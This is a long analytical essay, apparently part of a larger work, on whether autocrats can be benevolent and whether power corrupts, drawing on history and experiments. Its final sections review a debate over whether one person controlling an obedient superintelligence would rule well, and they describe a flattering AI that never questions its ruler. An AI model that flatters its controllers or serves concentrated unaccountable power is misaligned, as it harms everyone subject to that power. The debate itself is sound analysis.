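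### Atatürk's reforms and his one attempt at opposition

Mustafa Kemal, later called Atatürk, led the Turkish national movement to victory in 1922 and became the republic's first president the next year. He replaced religious family law with a version of the Swiss civil code, which banned polygamy. Women could vote in national elections from 1934, ten years before women in France. He switched the country to a Latin alphabet in 1928, and literacy roughly doubled within a decade from a very low level. He avoided wars after 1923 and made peace with Greece, which had recently invaded Turkey. In 1937 he gave his farms to the state.

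Atatürk was much less willing to share power. In 1926 courts had more than a dozen people hanged over a plot to kill him, including some former allies who probably had little to do with it. In 1930 he asked a friend, Fethi Okyar, to found an opposition party. The party drew such large and angry crowds that Okyar closed it after three months rather than oppose Atatürk. In 1937 and 1938 the army crushed resistance in the mainly Kurdish region of Dersim. The state's own records put the death toll at over 13,000, and other estimates are much higher.

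His successor, İsmet İnönü, had similar power but accepted more limits on it. He allowed opposition parties after the Second World War and left office when he lost the election of 1950. He had an incentive to accept these limits, because Stalin was threatening Turkey and İnönü wanted support from Western democracies.

### Joseph II and reform by decree

Joseph II ruled the Habsburg monarchy, which included Austria, Bohemia, Hungary and most of what is now Belgium. He shared power with his mother, Maria Theresa, from 1765 and ruled alone from 1780 until he died in 1790. Of the seven rulers, he is the closest example of a well-meaning person trying to improve a society by giving orders.

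There is good evidence that he meant it. He gave most of the fortune he inherited from his father to the treasury. He lived plainly, travelled widely under a false name to see how people lived, and let ordinary people hand him petitions in a palace corridor. He had no surviving children, so he was not building an estate for them. He had other motives too, since peasants paid most of the taxes and he wanted a large army. But he could have raised money with far less trouble by leaving the nobility and the Church alone.

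He issued thousands of decrees in ten years. Some of the most important were these:

| Order | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Toleration of Protestants and Orthodox Christians (1781), and wider rights for Jews (from 1781) | Catholic clergy; the pope travelled to Vienna to object | Lasted |
| Serfs may marry, move and choose a trade without their lord's consent (1781, Hungary 1785) | Landowners | Lasted |
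| Closure of monasteries that did not teach, nurse or do other practical work | Catholic clergy | Mostly lasted |
| Burial in sacks, with reusable coffins (1784) | Almost everyone | He withdrew it within months |
| German as the language of government in Hungary (1784) | Hungarian nobles | He withdrew it in 1790 |
| New courts and administration in the Austrian Netherlands (1787) | Provincial assemblies, clergy | Revolt; his successor restored the old system |
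| A uniform land tax, and cash payments in place of forced labour (1789) | Nobles | His successor withdrew it in 1790 |

The land tax was the boldest of Joseph's reforms. He had officials survey the monarchy's farmland, then decreed that peasants should keep 70 per cent of what their land produced. About 12 per cent would go to the state and at most 18 per cent to the lord, who could no longer demand unpaid labour. Nobles stood to lose a large part of their income. Many peasants were unhappy too, because they had to pay in cash or had hoped to owe nothing, and some stopped working for their lords.

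Counting on Joseph II's support could be dangerous. In 1784 thousands of peasants in Transylvania rose against their lords, believing that the emperor was on their side. Joseph sympathised with some of their complaints, but he sent the army, and two of the leaders died on the wheel. The following summer he extended personal freedom to Hungary's serfs.

Nobody had the legal power to overrule Joseph II in most of his lands, but he needed local nobles to carry out his orders. In Hungary, county officials delayed or ignored them. He had refused to be crowned there because a king of Hungary had to swear to respect its constitution, and his refusal gave opponents a legal argument that he wasn't properly king. In the Austrian Netherlands, he cancelled the charter of Brabant, the largest province, in 1789, and by the end of the year rebels had driven out his troops.

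Joseph II made his reforms harder to carry out by joining Russia's war against the Ottoman Empire in 1788, partly to keep his alliance with Catherine the Great. Disease killed tens of thousands of his soldiers, food prices rose, and the army was far away when he needed it at home. In January 1790, three weeks before he died of tuberculosis, he faced a possible revolt in Hungary and withdrew all his reforms there except religious toleration, the serfs' personal freedom and his reorganisation of parishes.

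Joseph II's brother Leopold II made peace with the nobles by giving up the land tax, and forced labour survived until the revolutions of 1848. Leopold had thought harder than Joseph about limiting a ruler's power. As ruler of Tuscany he had drafted a constitution that would have given an elected assembly a say over taxes and laws, but he never put it into effect.

Leopold and the chancellor, Prince Kaunitz, both disagreed with Joseph, and he read many complaints himself, so his reign doesn't fit the theory that rulers fail because frightened subordinates hide the truth. But he tended to assume that people who objected were defending their privileges. This was often true, so he had little reason to notice when it wasn't, as with the coffins. Towards the end of his reign he tightened censorship, which he had relaxed in 1781, and relied more on a secret police.

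Joseph II's well-intentioned reforms also harmed people. In 1787 he largely abolished the death penalty, partly because he thought long punishments deterred crime better. He sent convicts to haul barges up the Danube instead, and many died from the work.

The reforms that lasted mostly let people do things they had not been free to do, such as worship in their own way or leave the village. These reforms needed less cooperation from officials than a land survey or a new language of government did. The pattern comes from one reign and could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a ruler can grant freedoms by decree more easily than redesign a society.

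### Marcus Aurelius and his son

Marcus Aurelius was as powerful as anyone in the ancient Mediterranean, and his private notebook, the *Meditations*, shows him trying to deserve that power. In one entry he warns himself not to turn into a Caesar. When he became emperor in 161, he chose to share the title with his adoptive brother, Lucius Verus. When the general Avidius Cassius rebelled in 175, Marcus spared most of Cassius's family and reportedly had Cassius's letters burned unread so that he would not learn who else was involved.

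Marcus Aurelius's subjects suffered during his reign. A plague that began around 165 killed millions. He spent years fighting peoples who had crossed the Danube, and his victory column in Rome shows soldiers burning villages and beheading prisoners. In 177 he approved the execution of Christians in Lyon who refused to renounce their faith. Most of what we know about his character comes from senators, whom he treated well, or from writers who shared their outlook.

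Marcus Aurelius's greatest failure was his choice of successor. The four emperors before him had no surviving sons when they chose their heirs, so each adopted one, and the system had worked for over eighty years. Marcus had a son, Commodus, and made him co-emperor in 177, when the boy was fifteen. Commodus had excellent tutors, but as sole ruler from 180 he executed senators on suspicion, left government to favourites and fought as a gladiator. Conspirators had him strangled at the end of 192, and civil war followed.

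Marcus's alternatives were poor. A son he passed over would have been a natural leader for any rebellion, and the new emperor might have killed him for that reason. Even with better candidates, a good ruler can't guarantee a good successor. If each new emperor has a four in five chance of governing well, the chance of five good ones in a row is about one in three.

### Rulers who gave up power

A few people have given up great power voluntarily, but some of them had done terrible things first.

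Sulla marched his army on Rome, won a civil war in 82 BC and became dictator with no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Ancient counts of the victims range from about 500 to 4,700, and his soldiers also slaughtered thousands of prisoners. He then rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate, resigned within about three years and retired to the country. By then most of his enemies were dead, and tens of thousands of his veterans held land he had given them, so giving up office was much safer for him than for most dictators. Other politicians undid much of his constitution within a decade, and Julius Caesar later followed his example by marching on Rome.

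Diocletian, a general, took power in 284 and ended fifty years of near-constant civil war. He divided the empire among four rulers and, from 303, ordered the worst persecution of Christians in Roman history. He abdicated in 305 after a serious illness and made his co-emperor Maximian do the same. In 308, when colleagues asked him to return, he reportedly told them to come and see the cabbages he had grown. But his system of succession had already collapsed into war, and he no longer had the power to protect his own family. When one of the new emperors exiled his daughter, Diocletian pleaded for her return and failed.

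George Washington differs from the other cases because he never held unchecked power. As commander in the American War of Independence, he answered to Congress. In December 1776 Congress gave him wide emergency powers for six months, and he did not try to make them permanent. In 1782 he angrily rejected an officer's suggestion that he become king. The officer could not have made him king, but Washington did command an unpaid army that was close to mutiny. In March 1783 he persuaded his officers to obey Congress, and he resigned his command that December.

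In 1779 George Washington ordered an expedition that destroyed some forty Iroquois towns and their crops, and he kept people enslaved until he died. He voluntarily left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. Easterly and Pennings note that this precedent probably spared the United States damaging struggles over the leadership, a benefit that no measure of economic growth during his presidency would capture.

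### Which cases are evidence of benevolence

Joseph II is the best evidence of benevolence among these rulers because trying to govern well left him worse off. He gave away a fortune and antagonised the people who could most easily have made his life comfortable, for reforms that mainly helped peasants and religious minorities. But he also joined a costly war and accepted limits only when he was losing. His reign is evidence that a ruler can sincerely want to govern well, but it doesn't show that sincerity is enough.

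Marcus Aurelius is also credited with governing well, for his restraint towards rivals, though bad luck spoiled his results and a bad successor undid much of what remained. Atatürk is a partial case. He seems to have wanted power more for his reforms than for himself, but his government killed thousands of people who stood in the way.

Incentives and limits explain much more about the other four. Lee had to satisfy voters and investors, Deng had to contend with other party elders, and Park faced a threat from North Korea. Kagame has a stake in Rwanda's economy and donors to impress, and he has behaved worst in Congo, where neither gives him much reason to care what happens to the population. Any of the four might also have been benevolent, but they would probably have had reason to pursue growth even if they weren't.

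Joseph inherited power and Marcus was sixteen when an emperor arranged his adoption, so neither had to fight for it. That fits the idea that the struggle for power selects worse people, but two men picked from all of history for their good reputations can't establish it, and Commodus didn't have to fight for power either.

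## Whether power changes the person who holds it

Marcus Aurelius's son Commodus may always have been vicious, or supreme power at eighteen may have corrupted a man who would have behaved tolerably without it. Anyone choosing a ruler for good character needs to know which is more likely, because good character is not enough if power erodes it.

Three common explanations for bad rulers could all be true at once. Bad people may seek power more than others do. Power may reveal what people were already like, because they no longer have a reason to hide it. Or power may change people, so that someone who really was decent becomes less so.

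If the only problem is that bad people seek power, those who get it by birth or by lot should use it well. If power reveals character, rulers' conduct should change as soon as limits on their power are removed, and change back when the limits return. If power alters character, their conduct should get worse the longer they rule, and some of that change should last after they lose power.

Psychologists have found some evidence that power reveals a person's character and some that it changes it, according to *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review by Sturm and Antonakis. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes experiments in which people who felt powerful copied others less and were quicker to move or unplug an annoying fan. These people did what they wanted, which was harmless in this case. If power has the same effect on rulers, the results would be good under some and bad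 under others, depending on what they want.

### Leopold II in two countries

Leopold II of Belgium is unusually useful evidence because he held two very different amounts of power at the same time. He inherited the Belgian throne in 1865. Under the constitution, his acts took effect only if a minister also signed them, and parliament controlled the laws and the budget. He spent decades asking for a law to stop rich families from paying substitutes to do their sons' military service, and he signed it only in December 1909, three days before he died. In the meantime, Belgium banned factory work for children under twelve and gave all men over 25 the vote. Strikers, ministers and parliament deserve most of the credit for those reforms, but Leopold signed them and left the constitution alone.

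In 1885 other governments recognised King Leopold II of Belgium personally as sovereign of the Congo Free State, which was more than seventy times Belgium's size. He ruled it by decree from Europe, with no parliament to satisfy, and never visited. His government claimed all the land that the Congolese were not living on or farming. When demand for rubber tyres rose sharply in the 1890s, his officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to gather wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until the men met their quotas, and they burned villages and shot people who refused. Officers wanted proof that soldiers had not wasted cartridges on hunting, so the soldiers brought back severed hands, some of them cut from living people.

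Nobody knows how many people died, because nobody counted the population before the 1920s. The historian Adam Hochschild popularised an estimate that it fell by about half, or ten million. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson's reconstruction suggests a loss of roughly one to five million. These figures reflect a fall in births as well as deaths, including deaths from hunger and from diseases such as sleeping sickness, which spread as villagers fled and porters travelled. The number of people Leopold's soldiers killed directly is even less certain.

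People outside the Congo ended Leopold's rule there. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mainly guns and ammunition. He started a campaign, and in 1904 the British consul Roger Casement published a report full of witnesses' accounts. Leopold appointed his own commission of inquiry, which confirmed most of the charges. Under pressure from Britain, the United States and Belgian socialists, the Belgian parliament took over the Congo in 1908. Before the handover, Leopold bargained for a payment of 50 million francs and had most of the Free State's records burned.

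Leopold behaved very differently in Belgium and the Congo, and the obvious difference between the two countries is that the Congolese had no way to stop him, as Belgians did. His age and upbringing can't explain the contrast, since he ruled both countries in the same years. He had not fought his way to the throne either.

It is less clear that power changed Leopold. He was already looking for a profitable colony before he became king, and in 1862 he spent weeks in the archives in Seville studying how much Spain had made from its empire. If absolute power in Africa had corrupted his character, he should have behaved worse in Belgium too. There is a little evidence that he did, since he used Congo money, passed through front men, to finish a triumphal arch in Brussels that the government would not pay for. But he could not have done much more in Belgium even if he had wanted to.

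The Congolese were also foreigners whom Leopold never met and whom most Europeans of the time considered inferior. In the neighbouring French Congo, an elected government in Paris leased land to similar companies, whose agents also took hostages and killed people for rubber. Some of what happened in Leopold's Congo was therefore due to racism, distance and the price of rubber rather than to who was in charge.

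### Longer in office, slower growth

If power changes rulers gradually, countries should do worse the longer a ruler stays. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, tested this in 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. After allowing for factors such as investment, schooling, trade and global economic swings, they estimated that each extra year a ruler had been in office was associated with a fall of about 0.13 percentage points in annual growth. By that estimate, growth in a ruler's twenty-first year would be 2.6 points lower than in the first, a large difference given that average growth in the data was 1.6 per cent.

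| Countries or method | Change in annual growth per extra year in office (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Africa and the Near East | −0.13 |
| The same, with Latin America added | −0.09 |
| Five-year averages instead of single years | −0.09 |
| Monarchies and personalist regimes | −0.10 |
| Single-party regimes | −0.21 |
| States without a long history of government | −0.22 |
| States with a long history of government | About zero |

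They also found higher inflation under longer-serving rulers. Polity scores fell by about one point over 20 to 25 years of rule.

The estimates do not quite show that rulers get worse, because the method removes lasting differences between countries but not between rulers of the same country. If one ruler delivers growth of 4 per cent for ten years and the next delivers 1 per cent for thirty, growth averages 2.5 per cent in their first ten years and 1 per cent in later years, even though neither ruler changed. The method also assumes that growth has no effect on how long rulers last. If slumps bring rulers down, those who survive will tend to be the ones with good growth, and the true decline could be steeper than the estimate.

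Jones and Olken's study of sudden deaths points the other way, since countries gained no more when a long-serving ruler died than when a newer one did. But by a rough calculation, the study had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a decline of 0.13 points a year.

A fairer test compares the same ruler at different times. In *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, Nyrup (2020) did this with new data on members of governments and found that economic results under the same autocrat are better when a strong ruling elite or an organised civil society constrains him. As with other comparisons of this kind, though, the ruler may have purged his colleagues because he saw trouble coming, and that trouble could explain the worse results.

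Papaioannou and van Zanden changed their explanation between versions of their paper. In both, they argue that officials who fear the ruler stop telling him the truth, so his decisions get worse. In the 2012 version, they also suggest that an ageing ruler has less reason to care about the distant future, and so turns from Olson's stationary bandit back into a roving one. *The dictator effect* (2014), the published version, instead emphasises a change in the ruler's personality, which it calls the "winner effect". The term comes from research on animals, where winning one fight makes an animal more likely to win the next, partly by raising its testosterone.

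Growth figures cannot distinguish these mechanisms, because a misinformed ruler and an arrogant one can make the same mistakes. But the differences between countries suggest that personality change is not the main mechanism. It should happen wherever rulers stay long, yet the effect on growth disappeared in states with a long history of government. The effect was also about twice as strong in single-party regimes as under monarchs and personalist rulers, though that difference was only borderline significant.

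In a later blog post, *The Putin Cycle*, van Zanden (2020) says that dictators' results deteriorate after about eight to ten years, and that Russia fits the pattern. Its income per person doubled between 1998 and 2008, then grew by only 0.6 per cent a year until 2018. But oil prices rose several times over during the decade of fast growth, and the 2012 paper found no link between tenure and growth in oil-producing countries. The paper's estimates also assume a decline from the first year, either steady or gradually accelerating, so they can't show that rulers get good results at first and bad ones later.

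### Mugabe and Nero

Papaioannou and van Zanden chart Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe as an example of decline. Mugabe came to power in 1980 after a guerrilla war against white minority rule. He promised reconciliation, kept some white officials in their posts, and built schools and clinics quickly. From 2000 his supporters seized white-owned farms and the economy collapsed. By 2008 inflation had made the currency worthless. The army removed him in 2017, when he was 93.

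The massacres early in Mugabe's rule do not fit the story of a good ruler gone bad. Between 1983 and 1987 an army brigade trained by North Korea killed thousands of civilians, perhaps as many as 20,000, mostly in areas that supported his main rival. Mugabe had agreed to the training in his first year in office. Foreign governments that liked his moderate economic policies said little about the killings, and the fullest investigation, by Catholic and legal groups, was not published until 1997. Much of his reputation for starting well comes from people who judged him at the time by economic growth and school places.

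Several things changed at about the time Mugabe's economic policies got worse. The independence settlement had protected white farmers' land until 1990. In February 2000 he turned 76, and voters rejected his new constitution in a referendum. A new opposition party looked capable of beating him, and the farm seizures began within weeks of the vote. The change in his policies could therefore reflect twenty years in power, old age, the loss of a legal limit or the first serious threat to his rule.

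Nero became emperor of Rome in 54, aged sixteen, and the philosopher Seneca and the guard commander Burrus ran much of the government for him. A historian writing three centuries later reports that the emperor Trajan thought no other ruler had matched Nero's five good years. But according to ancient writers, Nero poisoned his stepbrother within months of taking power, and he had his mother killed in 59. His rule became more violent after 62, when Burrus died and Seneca withdrew. Nero could have behaved this way because he grew up and lost the men who supervised him, even if power had no effect on his character.

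The main accounts of Nero come from Tacitus, Suetonius and Cassius Dio, who wrote decades or more after his death. They shared the outlook of the Roman elite, some of whom he had executed, and they lived under emperors who owed their position to the fall of his dynasty. Some ordinary Romans apparently remembered him more fondly, since people kept putting flowers on his grave.

### Giving power to students at random

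Rulers don't gain power at random, but researchers can assign it at random to students in a laboratory. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide real money with followers sitting in the same room.

By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, in which case the followers lost 60 in total. Half the leaders could also take an extra 150 points, in which case the followers lost 180 in total. The biggest gain was worth about $8. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Bendahan and colleagues counted more followers and more options as more power.

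In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders who took extra money at their followers' expense. The Swiss figures are estimates from Bendahan and colleagues' statistical model.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
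|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both studies, leaders with more options were more selfish. Leaders with more followers were more selfish only in the first study, and the reason may be innocent. Three followers shared the loss of 60 points, so a selfish leader took 20 from each instead of 60 from one person. Some leaders may have thought this was less harmful.

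The effect of the fourth option does not have to mean that power changed anyone. Bendahan and colleagues' theory is that a leader weighs the money against the discomfort of breaking a social norm, and that power reduces the discomfort. In their model, a leader's satisfaction is

L + lx − c(p) × (x − n), for any x above n,

where L is the leader's starting money, x is how far the leader goes in taking from followers, l is the gain from each step, n is the most that the norm allows, and c(p) is the discomfort of each step beyond it, which falls as power p rises. A leader breaks the norm if l is larger than c(p).

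But some of the discomfort may come from breaking the norm, regardless of the amount taken. If breaking it feels about as bad to a leader as losing $5, they would not do it for an extra $3 but would for an extra $8. This leader would behave well with three options and badly with four, even though their conscience had not changed.

Giurge and colleagues' figures fit this simpler account quite well. Of the leaders with three options, 25 per cent took the extra 50 points. Of those with four, 29 per cent took the extra 50 and another 22 per cent took the extra 150. Most of the increase in selfishness therefore came from people choosing the new, more profitable option.

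In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through fifteen decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got a fourth, very profitable option.

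Most leaders who had said beforehand that they rejected the selfish option later chose it. In the last ten rounds, 47 per cent of those with low power never chose it, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 per cent as power increased, and stayed at about 14 per cent for leaders whose power did not increase.

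Students who scored high for honesty on a personality test took less at the start, but their honesty did not detectably protect them as their power grew. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to choose an honest ruler, though 72 people is a small sample for detecting such an effect. Power had a stronger effect on leaders who had high testosterone before the game. The experiment never took the extra power away. If it had, and the leaders had gone back to their earlier behaviour, that would have suggested that power revealed their character without altering it.

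### Whether good character protects

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) got a more hopeful result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* They measured moral identity, meaning how important traits such as being caring and fair are to a person's sense of self, in a survey of 173 working adults and an experiment with 102 students. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. In the experiment, students could take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their chances in a $100 lottery. Those who felt powerful took about 7.5 points if their moral identity was weak and 5.5 if it was strong, while the other students took about 6.5 either way.

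This supports the idea that power reveals character, but the students had no power over anyone. Some had written about a time when they felt powerful, and the rest about an ordinary day. Giurge and colleagues object that such methods let participants guess the purpose of a study, so they may behave as they think powerful people are supposed to.

Methods like this have also done badly in replications. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies, and in two of them the usual techniques did not even make people feel more powerful. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 2009 experiment on stereotyping with 295 people instead of 113 and reproduced only some of the original results. Diederik Stapel, who co-authored the 2009 experiment, later admitted inventing data for many of his papers. *Notes on the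 Psychology of Power*, a reading list on the subject, advises checking or avoiding anything connected with him.

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments that use subtle cues to influence behaviour. Only 17 per cent found a significant effect in the original direction, and none of the 52 replications by independent teams did. These results are a good reason not to rely on a result from 102 students, although not all the replications were studies of power. The experiments with real money are more trustworthy, though the repeat by Giurge and colleagues was slightly smaller than the original.

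There is a little evidence that power changes how people think as well as what they can do. Giurge and colleagues told their leaders what their role was, then gave them moral dilemmas on other topics. Leaders with three followers put about half a standard deviation less weight on general principles than leaders with one, but they did not take more money. Mead et al. (2018) found that putting people in charge of others raised their scores for entitlement and willingness to exploit people, but only if they already had high testosterone. Both studies measured people soon after they received power, so neither can show whether the change lasts.

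Taking $8 from a stranger in a laboratory study is very different from having people shot. Such studies might exaggerate the effect of power because everyone knows the money comes from the researchers and nobody will go hungry. They might also understate it, since a student leads for an hour, while a ruler may spend thirty years among flatterers with far more to gain. The experiments can show that ordinary people given power by chance become more willing to profit at others' expense, but not how many of them would tolerate a massacre.

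### Which explanation fits best

Bad people seeking power can't be the whole explanation, because Leopold inherited his throne and the students became leaders by chance. But none of this evidence rules out that the struggle for power makes the problem much worse.

The evidence best fits the idea that power reveals what people will do when nobody can stop them. Leopold behaved differently in Belgium and the Congo while ruling both, the autocrats Nyrup studied had worse results when they had fewer limits, and many students took more as soon as a more profitable option appeared. None of these findings needs a change of character to explain it. Forty years of good behaviour under supervision are therefore weaker evidence about a person than they seem, since Leopold's record in Belgium would not have predicted what he did in the Congo.

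Power may still change a person lastingly, but this is much harder to test. A ruler who has been in power for thirty years is also thirty years older, and may be ill. Old colleagues who could speak frankly have died or fallen from favour. The ruler has also made more enemies, which makes leaving office more dangerous. If these threats make rulers behave worse, a secure ruler might not decline in the same way, though whether security improves rulers is disputed. To separate these influences, researchers would need rulers who differ in how long they have held power but not in age, advisers or enemies, or former rulers whose conduct was measured before, during and after their time in power.

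## Whether rulers behave better when they are secure

Nearly every ruler in history could have lost power, and many expected prison or death if they did. Some of what looks like corruption may therefore have been self-defence. If so, a ruler whom nobody could threaten might behave much better than past rulers have.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, argues for this view in detail in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). His essay concerns a person who controls an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It grew out of a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, who expects such a person to treat everyone else terribly. Much of Herd's reasoning would also apply to an empowered emulation.

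### Why secure power might improve people

Herd assumes that most people are "basically good", meaning only that they wish others more good than harm. He thinks this is true of most people whom psychologists class as psychopaths. He also thinks powerful people have somewhat worse temperaments than average, but not drastically worse.

He attributes past cruelty mainly to rivalry, fear, scarcity and bad information. He argues that Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income, that sadism was rare, and that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced financial ruin. Kings who lost power struggles risked torture and death, sometimes for their families too. As an example of bad information, he describes a Soviet party boss in Ryazan who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production. The man had so many animals slaughtered that output later collapsed, and he killed himself in disgrace.

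A person in sole control of a superintelligence would have no rivals, and so no reason to fear being killed by one. The AI could make everyone rich while taking almost nothing from the ruler. It could tell the ruler the truth, since it would have no career to protect. Herd thinks an AI that competent would be unlikely to flatter by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked.

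His slogan is that secure power "probably purifies". He expects a secure ruler's conduct to improve first and character to follow, because he thinks circumstances shape character more than most of us assume. The ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect, and could listen to critics without fearing them.

Herd estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good results if one powerful person controls a superintelligence indefinitely, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a very bad result for the people most likely to gain that control. These ranges leave almost no probability for a mediocre result, because he doubts that a ruler with centuries to think would settle for one. He based the estimates on personal judgement rather than calculating them from a set of cases.

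He admits that his guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises, and that everything he knows about late serfdom comes from asking two AI models. He accepts that reflection would not reform a truly horrible ruler, and that a decent one might never correct a huge moral mistake, such as ignoring the suffering of sentient AIs. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, and that it would be safer still not to build such an AI until people have better plans. He defends one-person control only as less dangerous than giving everybody an AI that can invent new weapons.

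He clearly overstates how many more people died from mismanaged famines than from malice. He puts the ratio at ten to one or more, depending on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. For Hitler, Stalin and Mao, the ratio is only about three to one, even under the classification most favorable to the rulers.

### How much goodwill a ruler would need

The rest of the argument depends on how cheap generosity would become. Suppose a ruler helps people whenever

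wB > C,

where B is what the people gain, C is what helping them costs the ruler, and w is the weight the ruler gives to their welfare. Take a noble who values his serfs' welfare at a hundredth of his own. A reform would bring them benefits worth 20 and cost him 1. He refuses, because 0.01 × 20 is only 0.2. If machines cut his cost to 0.1, the same noble agrees. As the cost approaches zero, any positive w is enough.

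This is the most persuasive part of the essay. It explains how a person could behave badly under the ordinary conditions of history and well under extraordinary ones without becoming any kinder. It also means that evidence of selfishness does not refute Herd. The students who took their followers' money, for example, gained something by it.

But cost isn't the only reason people withhold help. A ruler may also want obedience or admiration, or want everyone to follow the right religion. If D is how much of that the ruler gives up by leaving people free, the condition becomes

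wB > C + D.

A superintelligence would push C towards zero but would not change D. If the noble's reform cost him no money but took away authority he valued at 0.5, he would still refuse it. The two debaters disagree mainly about how big D is.

### The reply from cousin_it

According to cousin_it, very unequal power has existed before, and the more absolute and unaccountable it was, the worse the subjects usually fared. His main example is Leopold II, who terrorised the Congo from the safety of Belgium. He concludes that abuse depends mostly on the size of the gap in power and much less on the ruler's other circumstances.

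Leopold forced people to work because he wanted rubber, but a ruler with a superintelligence would not need anyone's labour. So cousin_it gives an example of people whose labour the powerful did not need. The early United States had little use for Native Americans as workers, and it drove them off their land. Herd answers that scarcity was still the cause, because the settlers wanted the land. A future ruler might have so much territory that he could easily spare some for his favourite creatures, but cousin_it asks why those creatures would be humans. The ruler could design new ones he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest.

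Even a ruler who meant well might impose an ideology. The examples cousin_it gives are forcing gay people through conversion therapy and trying to create a New Soviet Man.

He doesn't expect the AI to prevent any of this, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would choose an AI that never questioned them. He points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on how the government used it. A flattering AI would let the ruler drift into a private world, probably a self-aggrandising one in which other people seemed less and less real.

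He thinks it would be even worse if several people each controlled a superintelligence, because any who spent resources on ordinary people would fall behind those who didn't. He would rather spread AI widely, and expects defences to improve along with new weapons. Herd thinks this is reckless, because a single weapon without a defence would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Both would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence.

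Another reader objected to Herd's essay, comparing it to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that an evil person is someone who will hurt others for a small gain, so a profit motive does not excuse a cruel ruler. Herd replied that rulers would no longer profit from cruelty, and that powerful people usually still have more empathy than sadism. If the gains do vanish, that answers the practical point, but not the point about character, because someone who behaves well only when there is nothing to gain by behaving badly has not become a good person.

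Another reader pointed out that many people are already physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a secure dictator might try to control people's opinions. Herd agreed that social anxiety would remain. He thought the easiest way to win approval would be to improve people's lives, but conceded that the ruler could also have the AI engineer their approval.

A third doubted that comfort improves anyone, and imagined giving unlimited power to a three-year-old who never had to face a difficulty. People often grow because events force them to, but the ruler could avoid all such events. The ruler might eventually ask the AI for help in becoming wiser, but might first make some other request that can't be undone.

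Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the ruler starts honest reflection and a 2 per cent chance that the ruler permanently rules it out, perhaps by ordering the AI never to report criticism. If the yearly chances are p and q, the chance that reflection comes first is p/(p + q), here one in three. Waiting a thousand years makes it almost certain that one of the two will happen, but the chance that reflection comes first is still one in three. Herd's centuries of reflection help only if good changes are more likely than bad irreversible ones.

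### How dangerous it has been to rule

Herd is right that rulers have lived in danger. According to the University of Cambridge, its criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. Violence, including accidents and battle, caused 22 per cent of their deaths, and murder alone 15 per cent. That is about ten murders for every 1,000 years of rule, so a king who reigned for twenty years had roughly an 18 per cent chance of being murdered. The killers most often wanted to put someone else on the throne.

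Modern dictators have had most to fear from their own colleagues. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) covers 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, just over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

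Most leaders who lose power irregularly are punished for it, according to the Archigos data. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) reports that, of the leaders who lost power this way between 1919 and 2003, 41 per cent were in exile within a year, 22 per cent had gone to prison and 18 per cent had been killed. Powell and Chacha found that all of sub-Saharan Africa's first post-colonial leaders who fell in coups before the army removed Mugabe in 2017 ended up imprisoned, exiled or dead.

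A ruler's fear of such a fate can lead to other people's deaths. In 1978 Idi Amin purged his inner circle, and two regiments of his army revolted. Survivors fled into Tanzania, and Amin started a war by sending soldiers after them. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers, apparently mutineers whom Amin's men had executed and left to look like battle casualties. Goemans found that leaders who started international conflicts were less likely to be removed by a coup or other irregular means, which gives a frightened ruler a reason to start one. His earlier work on the First World War concluded that German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they knew they were losing partly because of what would happen to them if they stopped.

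The same logic suggests that safety could make rulers more peaceful. In Debs and Goemans's formal model in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, leaders concede more for peace when they would face a milder punishment for losing office. This is some of the best support for Herd. But Weeks found that personalist rulers start more disputes partly because nobody can punish them for a failed war. The two findings are compatible, because a ruler may go to war out of fear of his generals or because he knows they can't punish him if he loses. Complete security would remove that fear but make him more willing to gamble on war, although a ruler with no foreign rivals would have nobody left to fight.

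### Whether threats make rulers repressive

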